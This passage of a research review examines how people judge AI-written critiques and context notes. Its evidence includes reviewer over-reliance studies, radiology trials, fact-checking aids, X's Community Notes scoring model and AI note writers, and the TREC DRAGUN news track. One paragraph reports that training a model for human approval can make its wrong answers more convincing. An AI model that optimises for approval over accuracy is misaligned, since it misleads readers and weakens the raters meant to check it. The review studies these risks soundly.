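Researchers who want to count how often critiques overturn correct judgements need work known to be sound and a verdict from each reader before and after the critique. No study of critiques of prose appears to have reported such a count. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study often gave up right answers after one-sided arguments, but they were assessing single claims.

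The closest study of working reviewers, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), describes how a company checks AI-generated video advertisements. Five employees reviewed 120 advertisements scene by scene, using a list of faults suggested by AI models. In 60 of these advertisements, they said the product looked wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers later checked the same 60 without the list and said so in only 26% of scenes. One of the two had also taken part in the first round, and said so in 57% of scenes with the list and 19% without it.

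Some of the extra faults may be false alarms. The reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, but only 46% of its findings were correct on other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output. The advertisements under review probably had more real faults than those scenes, so the 75% may be partly justified. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the 75% is due to reviewers trusting the AI too much.

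The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 warnings about mispronounced words, so they were not simply accepting everything. The list probably also caught faults that a tired person would miss. When the reviewer who worked both with and without the list did not have it, the share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first third of the advertisements to 12% in the last third. There was no such decline with the list. More time alone did not close the gap, since reviews without the list that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with it, still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the same advertisements with the list.

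A critique can also make readers' judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who relied on the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one paper and four readers, and the original reviewers had also seen the authors' reply. But if a shared critique draws everyone's attention to the same issues, readers will also share its mistakes, and their agreement won't reveal them.

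The best figures on expertise come from medicine, where the AI suggested answers instead of criticising them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
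|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group did much worse after a wrong suggestion. Less experienced doctors may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses improved less experienced doctors' accuracy but not specialists', and the gain was much smaller when the lists were biased. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which may make claims about omissions especially risky.

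### Showing quoted evidence without a verdict

Quoted evidence has the best record of the protections researchers have tried. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested ways to help people judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. One group of online workers had no help, and nine groups saw different parts of this output.

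The table covers the 280 sentences the checker was least sure about, and its verdicts on them were right only 60.5% of the time. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

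Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, the AI would have to be right at least about 74% of the time for the full output to serve readers better than search results and quotations alone. The results of Si and colleagues imply a similar threshold of 70%.

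The benefit of quotations depended on the readers' skill. After more practice, the same pool of workers' unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped them with the difficult ones. Si's participants also did worse with paragraphs and a wrong explanation (43%) than with paragraphs alone (54%), so evidence may not protect readers from a wrong explanation shown beside it.

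These experiments tested true and false claims, not omissions. A quotation would expose the invented decline in library visits, but it would also confirm the August figure. To judge the objection based on that figure, the reader needs a different quotation that gives the previous August's visits, and a critic who wants to win has no reason to supply it.

### Letting the other side answer

The writer of the library summary has a reason to quote the previous August's figure, so a reply seems the most promising protection against true but immaterial objections. However, no published experiment appears to have compared how people judge a wrong critique with and without the author's reply.

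In the nearest tests, people read arguments for both sides that did not respond to each other. One was the experiment by Si's team. In another, Jain and colleagues gave one group two full outputs from their checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These readers showed no sign of over-reliance, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help. They had about twice as much to read as any other group, so they may have ignored most of it.

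In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. These people were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although the team had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, not a significant gain. Their stated probabilities were less accurate than those of the others. Neither group beat the model, which was right on 75% of the questions.

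### Judging before reading the critique

A reader who reaches a verdict before seeing a critique might be less easily swayed by it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for critiques of a text.

Making a first judgement is not enough to protect people from wrong answers. Everyone in Recchia's experiment made one, but after talking to the model, they moved towards its answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone who was undecided at 50% to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that skipped the first judgement, so the shift might have been larger without it. Online research did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who did online research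 became more confident in the system's answers, including its wrong ones.

Reviewers may also dislike waiting for a critique. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried two AI tools, one that showed a review at the start and one that answered when asked. They mostly preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code. The study didn't measure their accuracy.

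### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score is useful only if readers act on it. The scores in Jain's experiment were fairly accurate, and those for the 280 difficult sentences were all 62% or lower. But when the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its score did significantly worse than people with no help. People who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly worse, but the team reports no direct comparison between seeing the verdict with and without a score, so the effect of the score is uncertain. Among the more practised workers, the full output with a score lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

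Everyone who had help was warned that it could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some workers a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Even with the warnings and the bonus, workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts relied on wrong ones.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The team accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it was tested on, so the gain may be smaller on new material.

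## Adding context to public posts and news articles

Most experiments on how people judge critiques have been small and artificial. Since 2021, volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) have written and rated critiques of real posts in a programme now called Community Notes, and their ratings decide which critiques the public sees. In a 2025 test for research teams, AI systems instead wrote background reports on news articles, meant to let readers draw their own conclusions.

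### How a note reaches the public

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading can write a short note about it, usually citing a source. A note under the boxing fan page's post about Klitschko's medal, for example, might have said that he auctioned it in 2012. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons for their rating. They don't have to label the post true, half-true or false. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will display it under the post.

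An early version of the system, called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, a rule that organised groups could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced a model that predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

where a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean, *μ*, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, measures how lenient this rater is. The viewpoint factors, *f*ᵤ for the rater and *f*ₙ for the note, are positions on a scale that the program infers from past ratings, and in practice they line up closely with left and right in politics. If both factors have the same sign, the model expects a higher rating. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and it serves as the note's score.

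Suppose the minister posts "We cut the debt by 15%", and two volunteers write notes giving the opening debt of 100, one sharply worded and one plain. Of the 40 people who rate both notes, 36 usually side with the opposition (*f*ᵤ = 1) and four with the government (*f*ᵤ = −1). Let *μ* be 0.5 and every rater intercept 0.

| | Sharp note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition supporters who find it helpful | 36 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
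| Government supporters who find it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint factor, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score, *i*ₙ | 0 | 0.25 |

For the sharp note, the model must satisfy 0.5 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so viewpoint explains all of the note's support and its score is 0. If X displayed notes that score above 0.2, only the plain note would appear, whereas the old 84% rule would have displayed only the sharp one.

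The model measures agreement between people who usually disagree, which does not guarantee truth because both sides may share a mistake. And if the government's supporters reject every mention of the opening debt, however plainly worded, the public will not see a note about it, even though the missing fact is true and material.

The real model also pulls every note's score towards zero, which has a larger effect on notes with few ratings. If we ignore viewpoints and give this pull the weight of five ratings, the plain note's score of 0.25 would fall to 0.22 with 40 ratings but to 0.17 with ten. At 0.17, the note would miss the threshold simply because too few people had rated it.

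### How many notes appear, and how late

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study from the R Street Institute think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI systems wrote 7.4% of them. Writers marked the post as "missing important context" in 59.5% of human notes and 80.3% of AI notes. They could mark several faults, and they marked "factual error" almost as often, so many of the notes address both an omission and a false statement.

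X displayed only 9.6% of these notes. Raters rejected another 4%, and the remaining 86% had no verdict when the study ended. Some of those were too recent or had too few ratings, and a separate filter had blocked others because their early ratings split sharply by viewpoint.

For notes that got a verdict, the median wait was about six hours, but one in ten took around 45 hours or longer. These times count from when someone writes the note, so readers of the post wait longer.

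Displayed notes seem to slow the spread of posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which spread fell by 62%. The delay before a note appears limits its total effect. If half of a post's reposts come before the note, a 46% cut in the rest lowers the total by only 23%.

The evidence on accuracy is narrower. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The study predates the AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. An accurate note can also be immaterial, like the objection about August visits to the library.

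### "Note not needed"

Raters who find a note unhelpful can tick "note not needed" as the reason. This lets them reject a critique that is true but pointless, an option most judges in the debate experiments did not have. R Street Institute found that raters ticked it in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes.

Many of the rejected AI notes were factually correct. One traced the origin of a character in a meme, although the post was only a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there.

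The tag is only a rough measure of false alarms, because a supporter of the minister could tick it under a note that matters. But Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the same difference between AI and human notes on the same posts. In ratings that were less than fully favourable, raters marked AI notes as not needed 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire and opinions literally.

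In the same comparison, raters also ticked "missing key points" in 38.4% of these ratings on AI notes and 39.0% of those on human notes. Notes written to add context can therefore leave some out, and the raters may be the only people who check for this.

### AI writers and the same human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that raters have found helpful.

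An AI writer's daily allowance then depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number that raters reject, divided by the number that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. An AI with a hit rate of 10% may write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may write 500. The average human writer's hit rate is about 1.4%, which would allow an AI only about five notes a day.

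Three studies compared how often AI-written and human-written notes reached the public. The third, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), covers roughly February to early May 2026.

| Study | Posts compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All posts with notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All posts with notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
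| Li and Bakker | The same posts for both | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The AI advantage in the first two rows comes partly from which posts each side writes about. People can annotate any post, including those hardly anyone will see, while AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts and found that X displayed the human notes more often.

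That comparison has the opposite bias, because the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the number that would have been displayed did not differ significantly.

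Raters favored the AI's notes, but by different amounts depending on their politics. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. People who rated both an AI and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When they preferred one, they chose the AI's note in 54.4% of cases. Raters praised the AI's sources and neutral wording, but those who objected to a note called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a human wrote it.

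### X's own writer

AI writers now produce about half of the notes the public sees. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news outlet Indicator.

X owns the largest AI writer, Community Writer. In June 2026, it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones while receiving 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time by discarding most of its work. The table shows what happened to the posts on Community Writer's widest list, which includes any post that a user has questioned, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true.

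| Stage, 2 to 29 June 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts will earn a displayed note | 116,649 |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Given a note that passed the quality checks | 8,981 |
| Given a note that X displayed | 946 |

One of the quality checks compares each draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, so the writer can avoid mistakes that raters have already penalized. Another program monitors each note's incoming ratings and can delete the note after as few as three.

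Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, counting both AI and human notes. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. The team takes the 42% to mean that human contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, but some may simply have found that the AI had already written one. However, R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly steady up to March, which suggests that AI notes were mostly an addition.

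The team that runs the system reported these results, and it measures success mainly by raters' approval. X also trains one of the Community Writer's two writing models on what raters have found helpful. Wen and colleagues showed that training for human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Community Notes has many more raters, from opposed political sides, which should make them harder to fool, but their approval is still not a test of accuracy. Because a few accounts write so many of the notes, a blind spot they share could affect a large share of what readers see.

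Combining human and AI effort on a single note has worked less well so far. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them after volunteers rate them and suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but X displayed only 1.8% of them. The median collaborative note attracted five raters, and when Grok produced a second version, only 41% of those who had rated the first came back. Still, more than three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note.

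### Background reports for news readers

In Community Notes, a crowd judges whether a piece of context should appear under a post. The DRAGUN track at the 2025 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) tested whether AI systems could help a single reader decide how far to trust a news article. DRAGUN stands for Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News. For each article, a system wrote ten ranked questions that a careful reader should investigate, and a report of up to 250 words with sources from a fixed collection of web pages. The system did not have to judge whether the article was true.

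Expert assessors researched each article on the open web and wrote a rubric of the points that mattered, weighted by importance. They then checked how much of the rubric each system covered. Suppose an article repeats the minister's claim, and the rubric gives a weight of 3 to the opening debt, 1 to who compiled the figures and 1 to how other countries fared. A system that asks only about the last two covers two of the three points but just 40% of the weight. The weighting penalises a system more than a simple count of facts would for missing the point that would change the reader's conclusion.

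In *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, a thesis by one of the track's organisers, Zhang (2026) reports that the best system covered only about a third of the weighted questions on average. Zhang concludes that knowing what to ask is now harder for a system than finding documents once it has a useful question. In an earlier version of the track, models' questions were less varied than experts' and overlapped little with them, much as model reviewers and clinicians often named different omissions in medical answers.

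The organisers also built an automatic judge so that others could test new systems. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) compares the judge's ranking of the systems with the human assessors' ranking, using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.872 for reports and 0.678 for questions, so the judge is less reliable on questions, the harder task. Ignoring ties, it put about 94% of pairs in the same order as the assessors for reports and 84% for questions.

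### An attack on the article as a guide to searching

The University of New Hampshire's entry used a critic to decide what to search for. *TREMA-UNH at TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) describes two versions, both running on a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. One critic looks for gaps and opposing evidence but is allowed to conclude that the article is credible. The other has to convince the reader that no part of the article is true.

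The system writes five search queries from the article and five from the critique, and keeps the best three passages for each query. A model then checks whether the evidence is enough. If it isn't, the system writes new queries aimed at the gaps and searches again, up to a set limit. It drops any critique that the evidence doesn't support and writes the questions and report from what remains.

In one example, an article linked instant noodles to heart attacks, strokes and possibly cancer, and warned that they contain TBHQ, a preservative derived from petroleum. The critique was that the study behind the article had found an association, not a cause. The system then searched and reported that the association held for women but not for men, and that regulators consider TBHQ safe at the levels allowed in food. A reader would need facts like these to judge how worrying the article is.

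A false objection does less harm in this design than in a critique shown directly to readers, because at first it only causes a wasted search. Farzi and Dietz deliberately tolerate invented objections for that reason. But the safeguard depends on the model that filters the evidence, and a search that starts from "no part of this is true" could fill the report with hostile passages, even if each one is accurate.

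We don't know whether the critique helped. Farzi and Dietz report no scores, and they don't compare the system with a version without a critic, or the two critics with each other. The noodle example shows that the method can produce useful context, but searching from the article alone might have found the same facts.

### What each design spends and where its errors go

Community Notes relies mainly on volunteers' time. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human note. At its estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 7.6 hours of work per AI note and 23 per human note. These totals include ratings of notes that were never displayed and ratings made after a note appeared, so a single note needs far fewer ratings to be displayed.

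Because X displays a note only after enough people from different sides agree on it, the system's errors are mostly failures to show useful notes. R Street Institute estimates that with fuller rating, X would have displayed about 6,200 AI notes in addition to the 5,673 it did display. That estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that raters would like the neglected notes as much as the ones they chose to rate, but some of the neglected notes must be useful.

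The Community Writer also misses some posts that need context. Its widest list contained 73.4% of the posts on which X displayed a human note, but only 55.8% remained after the first filter, so the model discarded about a quarter of the listed posts for which people had written a successful note. A looser filter would add many needless notes, for the same reason that false alarms overwhelm a reviewer of clinical notes when omissions are rare. Wrongly annotating 3% of the 682,889 posts would have produced about 20,000 needless notes in four weeks.

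X can also stop displaying a note after raters have approved it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which raters approved within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later X was no longer displaying it. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused X to stop displaying the note, but researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals.

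The DRAGUN systems need no volunteers, and a reader can finish a 250-word report in a minute or two. But even an article that omits nothing important gets ten questions and a report, and no crowd removes the needless points before they reach the reader. A report can also mislead the reader by looking thorough while missing the one fact that matters. On X, most posts have no note, and a reader can't tell whether nobody found a fault, the raters disagreed, or too few people looked.
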